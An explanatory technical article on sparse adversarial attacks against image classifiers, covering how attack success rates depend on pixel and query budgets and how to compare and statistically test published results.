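# Sparse adversarial attacks on ImageNet-scale classifiers: success rates at fixed pixel and query budgets

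## Changing a few pixels to fool an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier assigns it to a wrong class, although a person would still name the right one. A sparse adversarial attack changes only a small number of pixels but can give each of them any colour. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, fooled two standard classifiers on nearly every photograph they tried by changing 50 pixels out of 50,176, about 0.1% of the image.

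### Scores, labels and the margin

A classifier computes a score for each class and labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. Most networks also convert the raw scores (logits) into probabilities, which add up to one and rank the classes in the same order. In a four-class example from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, the output is (0.25, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45), so the label is the fourth class, which has the largest entry.

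The margin measures how far a picture is from getting a wrong label. It is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. With f_r(x) for the score of class r on image x, and y for the true class,

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_r(x), where the maximum runs over all classes r other than y.

If the fourth class in the example is correct, the margin is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. If changing a few pixels moves the output to (0.40, 0.10, 0.15, 0.35), the margin becomes 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 and the label switches to the first class. A negative margin always means a wrong label, and the images with a margin of exactly zero form the decision boundary. The margin has the same sign whether it is computed from logits or probabilities, though its size differs.

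An attacker who can see the margin can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. If a change lowers the margin from 0.20 to 0.12, for example, the attacker can build on it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against such attacks, describes the usual procedure as repeatedly lowering the margin until it turns negative or the query budget runs out.

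### Dense and sparse changes

The first adversarial examples against deep networks were dense, meaning the attacker changed practically every pixel slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts Szegedy and colleagues' original finding that on some datasets, including ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. A dense attack needs a cap on the size of the change, because a large enough change to the whole image would fool people too. One common cap, the l∞ bound, limits how much any colour value in any pixel can change.

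A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but it can change each of them by any amount. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) explains geometrically how this differs from a dense attack, using an image of three grey pixels. The image is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for the brightness of each pixel. A dense attacker searches a small region around the point. An attacker who may change one pixel searches three lines through the point, each parallel to an axis, and one who may change two pixels searches three planes through it. These lines and planes fill very little of the space, but they extend to its edges.

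Sparse changes are usually visible. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show an example where the attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, yet those pixels are easy to see because their colours clash with their surroundings. A person would still recognise a dog with forty oddly coloured dots on it. Croce and Hein nevertheless consider dense attacks less realistic, since they have to adjust every pixel and colour channel, while sparse attacks test how a classifier handles failed camera pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windshield. The comparison is loose because dirt lands in blobs and nobody picks its colour pixel by pixel, so a classifier that fails under a sparse attack might well cope with most dirty windshields.

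### The problem stated formally

Take an image x with N pixels, each made of a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, and let y be its true class. The attacker looks for a second image x′ that meets three conditions:

- x′ differs from x in at most k pixels;
- every colour value in x′ still lies between 0 and 1;
- m(x′) < 0.

The number k is the pixel budget, and k/N is the sparsity. The number of differing pixels is the l0 distance between the images, so these attacks are often called l0 attacks. For colour images, Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its three channels differs. Turning a grey pixel pure red uses one unit of the budget, as does changing its blue value slightly, so the budget gives an attacker no reason to keep the change to each pixel small.

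Some papers count colour channels instead of pixels. Croce and colleagues warn that these are different threat models whose results are not directly comparable. An attacker can alter up to 150 channel values with a budget of 50 pixels, but only 50 with a budget of 50 channels.

A solution consists of the set of pixels to change and the new colour for each. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives two reasons why this is hard to search. First, the set of permitted images is not convex. If two images each differ from the original in k pixels, their average may differ in 2k pixels and exceed the budget. Optimisation methods that take small steps through a permitted region therefore have no suitable region to move through. Second, a permitted change to a single pixel can be large, such as from black to white. A gradient predicts how an infinitesimal change would affect the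 scores, so its prediction may be wrong for a change of that size.

Croce and Hein study the related problem of finding the smallest number of pixels that changes the label. If that number is 30 for a given image, a budget of 50 pixels is enough to change the label, but a budget of 20 is not. In practice, no attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change. A method designed to minimise the number of pixels may also do worse at a fixed budget than one that uses the whole budget from the start.

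Adversarial patches change only a block of pixels, such as a 20×20 square, and adversarial frames change only a border. Both are sparse attacks with a fixed shape, and their success rates do not apply to attacks that can change pixels scattered anywhere in the image.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

The condition m(x′) < 0 describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, for example, altered a photograph of an ostrich so that the network labelled it a goose. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t beforehand and succeeds only if f_t(x′) is the highest score. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes targeted attacks on a network that classifies handwritten digits, such as altering a 0 until the network labelled it a 7.

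The targeted task is harder, often by a wide margin. Su and colleagues changed one pixel in images from the CIFAR-10 test set and tried each image against all nine wrong classes. For three networks, between 3.56% and 6.00% of these targeted attempts succeeded. When the goal was any misclassification, so that an image counted as fooled if at least one of its nine attempts worked, the rate was 22.67% to 32.00%, at least five times as high.

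The success of a targeted attack also depends on the target class. In the same experiments, it was far easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as an automobile. The effect can also be asymmetric, since many ships were classified as airplanes but few airplanes were classified as ships. Experimenters don't try every target for every image on a dataset with a thousand classes, so a targeted success rate also depends on which targets they happened to draw.

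### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. For example, the method of Papernot and colleagues calculates how changing each input pixel would affect each class score. It then changes the pixels that raise the target class's score while lowering the others, and repeats the process until the label switches or the distortion reaches the permitted limit.

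A score-based attacker cannot see inside the model but can submit images and read the scores. The local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan submits copies of the image that each have one altered pixel, reads the probability of the true class for each copy, keeps the pixels whose alteration lowered that probability most, and continues among their neighbours. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues is also score-based, as it needs only the probabilities.

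A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also tried this kind of attack, picking a pixel at random, giving it an extreme value and checking whether the label changed. On CIFAR-10, at their strongest setting, almost 80% of randomly picked pixels were enough on their own to change the label. However, that setting pushed pixels far outside the range of valid colours, so the altered inputs were no longer possible images and would not count as solutions to the problem above. Research on decision-based sparse attacks continues, and *SegPAR* (2026) develops one against segmentation models, which label regions of an image instead of the whole.

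Many papers use "black-box" for both score-based and decision-based access. In both cases the attacker learns about the model only through queries, so the problem also includes a query budget, which limits how many the attacker can make. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2015 that one can grade such attackers by how many trials they get.

### Three datasets

Researchers commonly test sparse attacks on three collections of labelled images: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, which holds handwritten digits at 28×28 pixels. They use STL-10 less often, but its images are between those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in size, which makes it useful for studying the effect of resolution. The table compares the three collections of colour photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet) and omits MNIST.

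| Dataset | Usual image size | Pixels (N) | Classes | 50 pixels as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 1,024 | 10 | 4.9% |
| STL-10 | 96×96 | 9,216 | 10 | 0.54% |
| ImageNet | 224×224 | 50,176 | 1,000 | 0.10% |

CIFAR-10 contains thumbnails of animals and vehicles. STL-10 also has ten classes of objects, but its images have nine times as many pixels. ImageNet photographs vary in size, so experimenters crop or shrink them to fit the network. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan took the central 224×224 pixels, while Su and colleagues resized every photograph to 227×227. The attacker then changes pixels in this prepared image, not in the original file.

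A pixel budget means little without the dataset, because image sizes differ so much. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, tests it with budgets of 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 and 300 pixels on ImageNet. The ImageNet budgets allow ten times as many pixels but cover only about a fifth as much of the image (0.2% and 0.6%, compared with 1% and 2.9%).

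Dataset names can also be misleading. Croce and Hein ran their largest experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has full-sized images but merges some of the original classes into nine broad groups. Confusing two classes in the same group no longer counts as an error, which presumably makes the attacker's task harder. The best-known figure for the one-pixel attack comes from the abstract of Su and colleagues, who report that it succeeded on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 images. But they used Kaggle's version of the dataset, which contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, and their sample included pictures that the networks had misclassified before the attack. On correctly classified images from the original test set, untargeted attacks succeeded on 22.60% to 35.20%. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives 70.97% for the same attack and describes it simply as a result on CIFAR-10.

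### From handwritten digits to photographs

The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues (2015) could turn almost any handwritten digit into any other, with a success rate of 97.10%, by changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 in a 28×28 image. A year later, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked ImageNet classifiers without gradients, using a local search that could change up to 750 pixels and changed 0.40% to 0.55% of the image on average, or roughly 200 to 275 pixels. In 2017, Su and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to change a single pixel and fooled AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 16.04% of 150 images. In 2019, Croce and Hein published CornerSearch, a score-based attack that tries extreme colours at single pixels and then combines the most promising ones. Its median solution changed 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on Restricted ImageNet, where it succeeded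 on 93.26% of the 89 images attacked. White-box methods developed in parallel, and *SegPAR* traces them from the saliency map through SparseFool and PGD0, a sparse form of projected gradient descent, to the more recent sPGD. When Croce and colleagues introduced Sparse-RS, a score-based random search, they argued that earlier score-based attacks either ignored the number of queries or needed too much computation to run on ImageNet. Sparse-RS was limited to 50 or 150 pixels and 10,000 queries per image, and sparse attacks became practical at this scale with such limits on both pixels and queries. By 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* treated a later score-based method, BruSLeAttack (2024), as the state of the art, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* names sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and score-based attacks, as the standard for evaluation.

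### Why anyone measures this

One purpose of these attacks is to estimate how robust a model is. Researchers run an attack on a set of test images and report either how many it fools or the robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly even under attack. The measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and it can be far too high, because a stronger attack might fool images that survived a weaker one. Croce and Hein ran several attacks on the same ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 10 pixels, and the robust accuracy was 57.0% under SparseFool but 2.2% under CornerSearch.

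The other purpose is to find out what an outside attacker could do. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that fails to stop because somebody has slightly altered a stop sign, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan mention the evasion of fraud and malware detectors. An outsider rarely has the model's weights. More often, they can only send images to a service that returns scores or a label, and that may charge for queries or detect a flood of near-identical ones. The useful figure for such an attacker is the success rate within a fixed budget of pixels and queries. White-box results don't provide this figure because they assume access to the model's weights.

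## Attack success rate at a fixed pixel budget

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which an attack succeeds within its budgets. Suppose an experimenter attacks n images with a pixel budget k and a query budget Q. Let s_i(k, Q) be 1 if the attack finds a version of image i that differs from the original in at most k pixels, gets a wrong label and takes no more than Q queries to find. Otherwise s_i(k, Q) is 0. Then

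ASR(k, Q) = (1/n) Σ s_i(k, Q), where the sum runs over the n images.

For a targeted attack, the sum is over pairs of an image and a target class, and an attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts the target class. White-box attacks usually have an iteration limit instead of the query budget Q.

Attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on both the pixel and query budgets, so it is hard to interpret without them. *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) reports results for its untargeted score-based attack on ResNet-50. With 20 pixels and 1,000 queries, the attack fooled the network on 58.8% of images. Raising the query budget to 5,000 increased the ASR to 72.4%, while raising the pixel budget to 100 instead increased it to 92.2%. With both increases, the ASR was 98.6%.

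Within a single run, the ASR cannot fall as queries accumulate, because an image still counts as a success after later queries. Raising k also cannot lower the ASR of the best possible attack, which could leave the extra pixels unchanged. A real attack starts a new search at each k, so it could do worse with more pixels, but in practice it nearly always does better.

### Images the classifier already gets wrong

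Experimenters differ in how they treat images that a network misclassifies before the attack. To measure the ASR of Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues took 500 ImageNet validation images and counted only those that the network initially classified correctly. To assess the robustness of the same networks, they used robust error, which is the share of all 500 images that the network gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong from the start.

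The clean accuracy A, meaning the accuracy without any attack, connects the two. The attack leaves a share 1 − ASR of the correctly classified images intact, so

robust accuracy = A × (1 − ASR), and robust error = 1 − A × (1 − ASR).

At k = 50, Sparse-RS had an ASR of 97.6% on VGG, another convolutional network, and 94.6% on ResNet-50. A different table in the paper gives 98.2% and 95.8% for the same attack, because it contains robust errors. The clean accuracy needed to check this follows from any other attack that appears in both tables. PGD0 with estimated gradients, for example, had an ASR of 49.1% and a robust error of 61.4% on VGG, so A = (1 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.491) = 0.758. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives 0.777. The conversions for Sparse-RS are then:

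- VGG: 1 − 0.758 × (1 − 0.976) = 0.982
- ResNet-50: 1 − 0.777 × (1 − 0.946) = 0.958

VGG correctly classified about 379 of the 500 images before the attack and 9 of those after it. ResNet-50 correctly classified about 389 before the attack and 21 of those after it.

The difference between robust error and ASR is (1 − A) × (1 − ASR), so it is close to zero for a very strong attack and large for a weak one. The ADMM attack, an older score-based method, fooled ResNet-50 on only 8.8% of the correctly classified images, yet its robust error was 29.0%, because the model misclassified about 22% of all images without any attack.

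Vo and colleagues also report accuracy under attack. They selected 500 images that the network classified correctly, so its accuracy on them is 100% before the attack and 1 − ASR under attack. For a network trained to resist dense attacks bounded in Euclidean distance, they report 66.4% accuracy under attack with 100 pixels. This is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 57.9% because the clean figure also counts images the network misclassifies without an attack. Over all test images, its robust accuracy would be about 0.579 × 0.664, or 38%, assuming the 500 images are typical of those it classifies correctly.

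The relation is also useful for checking results. For the undefended ResNet-50, Vo and colleagues report accuracies under Sparse-RS that are exactly one minus the ASRs in their appendix, at all four pixel budgets the two tables share. For their own attack, the accuracies are 0.4 to 3.6 points lower than one minus the ASR, presumably because they come from a separate run. At 20 pixels, for example, the ASR is 72.4%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 27.6%, but the reported accuracy is 24.0%.

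Some papers report robust error as ASR. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) presents a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change. If the network already mislabels an image, the attack returns it unaltered, and a change of size zero counts as a success at every k. The paper reports an ASR of 76.9% at k = 24 on an ImageNet network trained against dense attacks. Vo and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 62.4% for what appears to be the same network. If that figure applies here, about 38% of the images counted as successes before the attack began, and the ASR on correctly classified images was 1 − 0.231 / 0.624, or 63%.

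After conversion to ASR, results from separate papers can agree quite well. *Sparse-RS* and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* both test Sparse-RS on a standard ResNet-50 with 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. The first reports an ASR of 94.6%. The second reports a robust accuracy of 5.3%, which corresponds to an ASR of 93% at a clean accuracy of about 76%.

None of these conversions works for targeted attacks. When the network already misclassifies an image, it rarely predicts the target class, so the image can't automatically be counted as a success. Croce and colleagues therefore report only success rates for their targeted experiments.

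### Counts and fractions

Some papers give the pixel budget as a count, and others give it as a fraction of the image. The table converts common budgets for the three image sizes.

| Pixels changed | ImageNet (50,176 pixels) | STL-10 (9,216 pixels) | CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.22% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
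| 200 | 0.40% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 5.4% | 49% |

A budget of 1.0% means 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and about 500 on ImageNet. Those 500 pixels would cover almost half of a CIFAR-10 image.

Authors make mistakes with these small percentages too. In one figure caption, Vo and colleagues equate 0.04% of a 224×224 image with 40 pixels, but 0.04% is 20 pixels and 40 pixels is 0.08%. The difference matters because at 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, their attack's ASR rose from 72.4% at 0.04% to 90.8% at 0.08%. A reader who relied on the caption would think the attack needed 40 pixels to reach 72.4%, when it needed 20.

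Sparsity thresholds written as plain fractions can also be misread as percentages. *RLGPA* (2026), which introduces a decision-based attack, sets its thresholds on ImageNet at 0.001 for untargeted attacks and 0.005 for targeted ones. These are 0.1% and 0.5%, or about 50 and 250 pixels if the fraction refers to pixels. Misread as percentages, they would allow less than one pixel and about two and a half pixels.

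A reported fraction may also be an average over the whole dataset rather than a limit on each image. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) examines attacks in which a trained network generates the altered image without querying the target. Earlier work on such attacks reported the average share of pixels changed, so an attack could use more pixels on difficult images and fewer on easy ones. The usual target was 10%, or about 5,000 pixels.

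Song and Jung then applied the 10% limit to each image instead of to the average, and the ranking of the attacks reversed. Under the average limit, two of the generator attacks, GPG and TSAA, had success rates of about 21% and 16%, averaged over ten target networks. Under the per-image limit, these rates fell to 7.95% and 6.41%, because more than 60% of the images they altered exceeded it. PGD0 and a version of sPGD, which obey the limit on every image, stayed at 12.82% and 13.60% and now ranked highest. All these attacks could change each colour value by only 10 of 255 levels, so their success rates are not comparable with those of Sparse-RS. Averaging would cause the same problem at any allowed colour change.

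### Pixels and colour channels

Researchers often call the individual colour values features, and a 224×224 image has 150,528 of them. An attack with a budget of 50 features can change all three channels in 16 pixels or one channel in each of 50 pixels.

A change to k features touches at most k pixels, and a change to k pixels alters at most 3k features. The best ASR that any attack could reach with k pixels therefore lies somewhere between the best with k features and the best with 3k features. How far apart these are is a question for experiment. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS with both types of budget:

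| Sparse-RS on ImageNet | VGG, pixels | VGG, features | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, k = 50, robust error | 98.2% | 92.8% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Targeted, k = 150, success rate | 98.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 80.0% |

On ResNet-50, the untargeted difference is only seven points, but the number of surviving images more than doubles, from 21 to 56. The corresponding ASRs are 94.6% and 85.6%. The targeted success rate drops by more than fifteen points.

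Comparing a pixel budget with a feature budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. PDPGD, a white-box attack whose budget is counted in features, had a targeted success rate of 94.2% on ResNet-50 with 150 features. Sparse-RS had a rate of 95.6% with 150 pixels, but only 80.0% with 150 features.

Cinà and colleagues also measure their budgets in features, including the budget of 24 in the example above. Their ImageNet results at k = 100 and k = 150 are therefore for 100 and 150 features, not pixels, although a solution that changes at most 100 features also changes at most 100 pixels.

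### Attacks without a budget

Sparse-RS is a fixed-budget attack. The experimenter sets k in advance, and the attack changes k pixels in every query, aiming only to push the margin below zero. A minimum-norm attack such as σ-zero instead searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the experimenter afterwards counts the images whose solution has size k or less. One run therefore yields the ASR at every k, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each.

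An ASR obtained in this way can depend heavily on the threshold. *RLGPA* reports an ASR of 99.0% with a median sparsity of 0.0085. These figures must be for CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 0.01, because the paper's ImageNet thresholds are below that median. If the threshold had been just under 0.0085, about half of the attacks would have failed.

Reading the ASR off afterwards can also make an attack look weaker than it could be at a given budget. Suppose a minimum-norm attack runs out of queries on an image after reaching 53 pixels. This counts as a failure at k = 50, but a search that used exactly 50 pixels from the start might well have succeeded. On an easier image, the attack may use most of its queries to get from 50 pixels down to 12, which does not improve the ASR at k = 50. This method cannot overstate the attack's success, because every counted success is a misclassified image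 within the budget.

The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Several minimum-norm attacks did badly when Croce and colleagues evaluated them at k = 50. CornerSearch reached a robust error of 72.0% on ResNet-50 with 600,000 queries per image, compared with 95.8% for Sparse-RS with 10,000. But the two attacks differ in much more than their objective, and Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on only 100 images because it needs so much computation.

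Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero to the end and read off the ASR at k = 24 and k = 50, then ran it again, stopping as soon as it had a solution within the budget. On four CIFAR-10 networks, the two procedures never differed by more than 0.6 points. This is expected because σ-zero keeps the smallest solution it has found, so an image that would stop the short run also counts as a success in the long one. Stopping early saves queries (about 650 instead of 2,000 per image in one case) but does not turn σ-zero into a search designed for 24 features, so the experiment cannot show how much such a search would gain.

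Comparisons with true fixed-budget attacks have given conflicting results. Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero outperformed all the fixed-budget attacks they tried in 17 of 18 configurations. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, however, σ-zero failed on 19% to 37% of images on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks at k = 20, while sparse-AutoAttack failed on 5% to 14%. The second comparison ran σ-zero for ten times as many iterations, so a shortage of iterations is unlikely to explain its higher failure rate.

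The more likely explanation is that the first comparison counted features and the second counted pixels, while σ-zero minimises features in both. Recolouring 20 pixels completely changes up to 60 features, so σ-zero's objective favours a solution that changes one feature in each of 25 pixels, which fails at a budget of 20 pixels. Its poor result in the second comparison therefore reflects both the change of unit and the lack of a fixed budget, and nobody can tell from these numbers how much is due to each. These disadvantages do not always matter, since on two robust ImageNet networks at k = 50, σ-zero was statistically level with the fixed-budget attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces.

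### Sampling error

An ASR measured on a few hundred images is an estimate of the rate over all images of that type. If the true rate is p and the images are a random sample of size n, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives 95% confidence intervals for 500 images, calculated with Wilson's method, which is standard and never gives an upper limit above 100%.

| Observed ASR | Images fooled out of 500 | 95% interval |
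|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 80% | 400 | 76.3% to 83.3% |
| 90% | 450 | 87.1% to 92.3% |
| 95% | 475 | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| 99% | 495 | 97.7% to 99.6% |

In the formula, n is the number of correctly classified images. The Sparse-RS success rates of 97.6% and 94.6% are therefore based on about 379 and 389 images rather than 500, with intervals of 95.5% to 98.7% and 91.9% to 96.4%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled both networks on every correctly classified image. On ResNet-50, 389 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%.

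Smaller samples can give strange results. SAPF, a white-box attack, is so slow that Croce and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. Its robust error on ResNet-50 is 18%, lower than the 22% of the full 500 images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The standard error of a 22% rate on 100 images is about four points, so SAPF probably fooled the network on few images or none, and its 100 images were probably slightly easier than average by chance.

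Targeted experiments raise a further difficulty because attempts on the same image are not independent. Vo and colleagues, for example, made 1,000 attempts by attacking each of 200 correctly classified ImageNet images towards five randomly chosen classes. All five attempts are likely to fail on an image that the network classifies with very high confidence, while several may succeed on one close to the decision boundary. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per image and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same image.

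With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. At ρ = 1 they are equivalent to only 200, since the other four attempts on each image add no information. Their ASR of 82.7% with 200 pixels and 10,000 queries has a margin of error of about ±2.3 points if the attempts are independent, ±4.1 if ρ = 0.5 and ±5.2 if ρ = 1. The true ρ cannot be calculated from the overall success rate, but an experimenter with the individual results can estimate the error without it by resampling whole images, each with all five of its attempts.

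The same applies to the larger evaluation sets. The paper's 9,000 CIFAR-10 pairs come from 1,000 images with nine target classes each, and its 60,094 STL-10 pairs come from roughly 6,700 images. Both samples are still much larger than the ImageNet one, so small differences between attacks are more reliable on those datasets.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

When two attacks are tested on the same images, only the images on which one succeeds and the other fails can show which attack is better. Most images are either easy for both or hard for both. Checking whether the attacks' intervals overlap wastes information because it doesn't use the paired results for each image.

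McNemar's test uses only these images. Let b be the number that only the first attack breaks and c the number that only the second breaks. If the attacks are equally strong, each of these b + c images is equally likely to count toward b or c. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

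*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares its own attack, GRS, with the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows four of the comparisons, with p-values calculated from the paper's counts. The GRS and sAA columns give robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Salman and Wong are two networks trained to resist dense attacks, named after their lead authors.

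| Network | k | GRS | sAA | Only GRS breaks | Only sAA breaks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman ResNet-50 | 20 | 20.3% | 19.1% | 22 | 34 | 0.14 |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 100 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 17 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 6 | 13 | 0.17 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

The first two differences are both 1.2 points, but only the second is significant, because the attacks in that comparison disagreed on far fewer images and the disagreements were more one-sided. In the last row, the ensemble broke every image that GRS broke and six more. The separate intervals for the two robust accuracies (0.5% to 1.7% and 0.1% to 0.9%) overlap, so comparing only those intervals would miss the difference.

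Most papers on sparse attacks report only the totals, which are sometimes enough to show that a difference is significant. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, Vo and colleagues report an untargeted ASR of 98.6% for BruSLeAttack and 95.4% for Sparse-RS. If these rates come from 500 different images, BruSLeAttack failed on 7 and Sparse-RS on 23. The evidence for BruSLeAttack is weakest if the two attacks never failed on the same image, which makes b = 23 and c = 7. Even then p is about 0.005, so the difference is significant however the failures overlap.

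The same experiment also tested a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another. The rates were 92.6% and 92.2%, a difference of two images, which could not be significant regardless of which images the failures fell on. The totals are not enough to determine whether the targeted results differ significantly, because McNemar's test assumes independent observations and the five attempts on each image are not independent.

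*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with the ensemble in 18 main settings. Even if the attacks were equally strong, about one of these comparisons could show a significant difference by chance. The paper found nine significant differences, eight of them in favour of GRS, which is too many to explain by chance alone.

McNemar's test also treats each attack's results as fixed, although a random search can break different images when it is rerun. On the ImageNet networks at k = 50, robust accuracy under GRS had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points over three random seeds. That is small compared with most of the differences between attacks, but it changed the outcome of one significance test. On the standard ResNet-50, the ensemble was significantly stronger than GRS with only one of the three seeds.

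## Query budgets and how query efficiency is reported

A query is one image submitted to the model, together with the output that comes back. A batch of 100 images counts as 100 queries, and a candidate image counts even if the attack then discards it. A random search that tests one new set of pixels per step uses one query per step, but other attacks use more. When Croce and colleagues adapted PGD0 to work from scores alone, they estimated its gradient by shifting the image slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the two losses. Each comparison takes two queries, so at one comparison per step, a limit of 10,000 queries allows at most 5,000 gradient steps. Their targeted version makes 50 comparisons per step, which allows at most 1,000 steps in 100,000 queries.

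Price and the risk of detection limit an outside attacker's queries. *STROKE* (2026), which introduces an attack that covers parts of an image with a few slanted rectangles, also lists delay and possible rate limits.

Vo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, with a limit of 5,000 queries and 0.5% of the pixels. BruSLeAttack obtained the chosen label on all ten images they tried, while Sparse-RS failed on five according to their tables and four according to their text. Ten images are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. Even a difference of five images between the attacks is not significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.06).

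Researchers who attack their own copy of a model have no rate limit, but every query takes computation. With a limit of 10,000 queries per attack, the 1,000 targeted attacks that Vo and colleagues ran on each ImageNet network could take ten million queries. Their 60,094 attacks on STL-10 had a lower limit of 4,000 queries each but could take about 240 million in total.

### Budgets in use

The table lists the main limits for score-based attacks.

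| Task | Queries per attack | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | Vo and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 10,000 | Croce and colleagues; *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
| STL-10, targeted | 4,000 | Vo and colleagues |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | Vo and colleagues |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 10,000 | Croce and colleagues; *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
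| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | Vo and colleagues |
| ImageNet, targeted | 100,000 | Croce and colleagues |

Decision-based attacks usually get larger budgets because a label carries less information than a set of scores. Vo and colleagues gave SparseEvo, a decision-based attack, 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on ImageNet, compared with 500 and 10,000 for the score-based BruSLeAttack.

The tenfold difference in budget between the last two rows greatly affects the results. In Croce and colleagues' targeted experiment on ResNet-50 with 150 pixels, Sparse-RS reached the target class on half of the images within 6,960 queries, on about 80% within 20,000 and on 95.6% within 100,000, so its success rate at 10,000 queries was between 50% and 80%. Comparing the 95.6% with another attack's result at 10,000 queries would mostly measure the difference in budget.

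### Curves, checkpoints and averages

The most complete way to report query efficiency is to plot the attack success rate against the number of queries. Croce and colleagues publish such curves for their ImageNet attacks, and the curves show where extra queries begin to add little. In the targeted experiment on VGG, Sparse-RS needed 20,000 queries to reach a success rate of about 90%, and the remaining 80,000 added only about eight percentage points.

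Vo and colleagues also report the ASR at fixed checkpoints, such as 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 queries. Two attacks can be compared by their ASR at the same number of queries or by the number of queries each needs to reach the same ASR, and the two comparisons can give quite different impressions. On STL-10 with 50 pixels, BruSLeAttack had an ASR of 94.1% at 4,000 queries, 2.5 points higher than Sparse-RS at 91.6%. But BruSLeAttack had already reached 92.6% at 3,000 queries, so it beat Sparse-RS's 4,000-query result with a quarter fewer queries. Its lead was larger at 1,000 queries, at 4.6 points.

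The third way is to report the mean or median number of queries per image. If each failed attack counts as having used the whole limit Q, both numbers follow from the curve. The median is the number of queries at which the ASR reaches 50%. The mean is

mean queries = Σ [1 − ASR(k, q)], where the sum runs over q = 0, 1, …, Q − 1.

An image that the attack first fools on query 200 has not been fooled after 0, 1, …, 199 queries, so it contributes to 200 terms of the sum. An image that the attack fails to fool contributes to all Q terms. The mean is therefore the area above the curve, and it is low only if the attack fools most images early.

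Checkpoints give much less information about the mean, because they don't show when successes occurred between them. For the STL-10 example, the four published success rates put BruSLeAttack's mean between 403 and 1,344 queries and Sparse-RS's between 538 and 1,454. Both attacks achieved more than four fifths of their final successes before the first checkpoint. BruSLeAttack led at every checkpoint, but the ranges overlap, so the table alone isn't enough to show that it had the lower mean.

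### How failures change the mean

An attack that never succeeds has no number of queries to success, so query averages need a rule for handling failures. Croce and colleagues count each failure as using the full query limit and average over all correctly classified images, so that they can compare attacks with different success rates. Averaging over successes only can make a weak attack look efficient.

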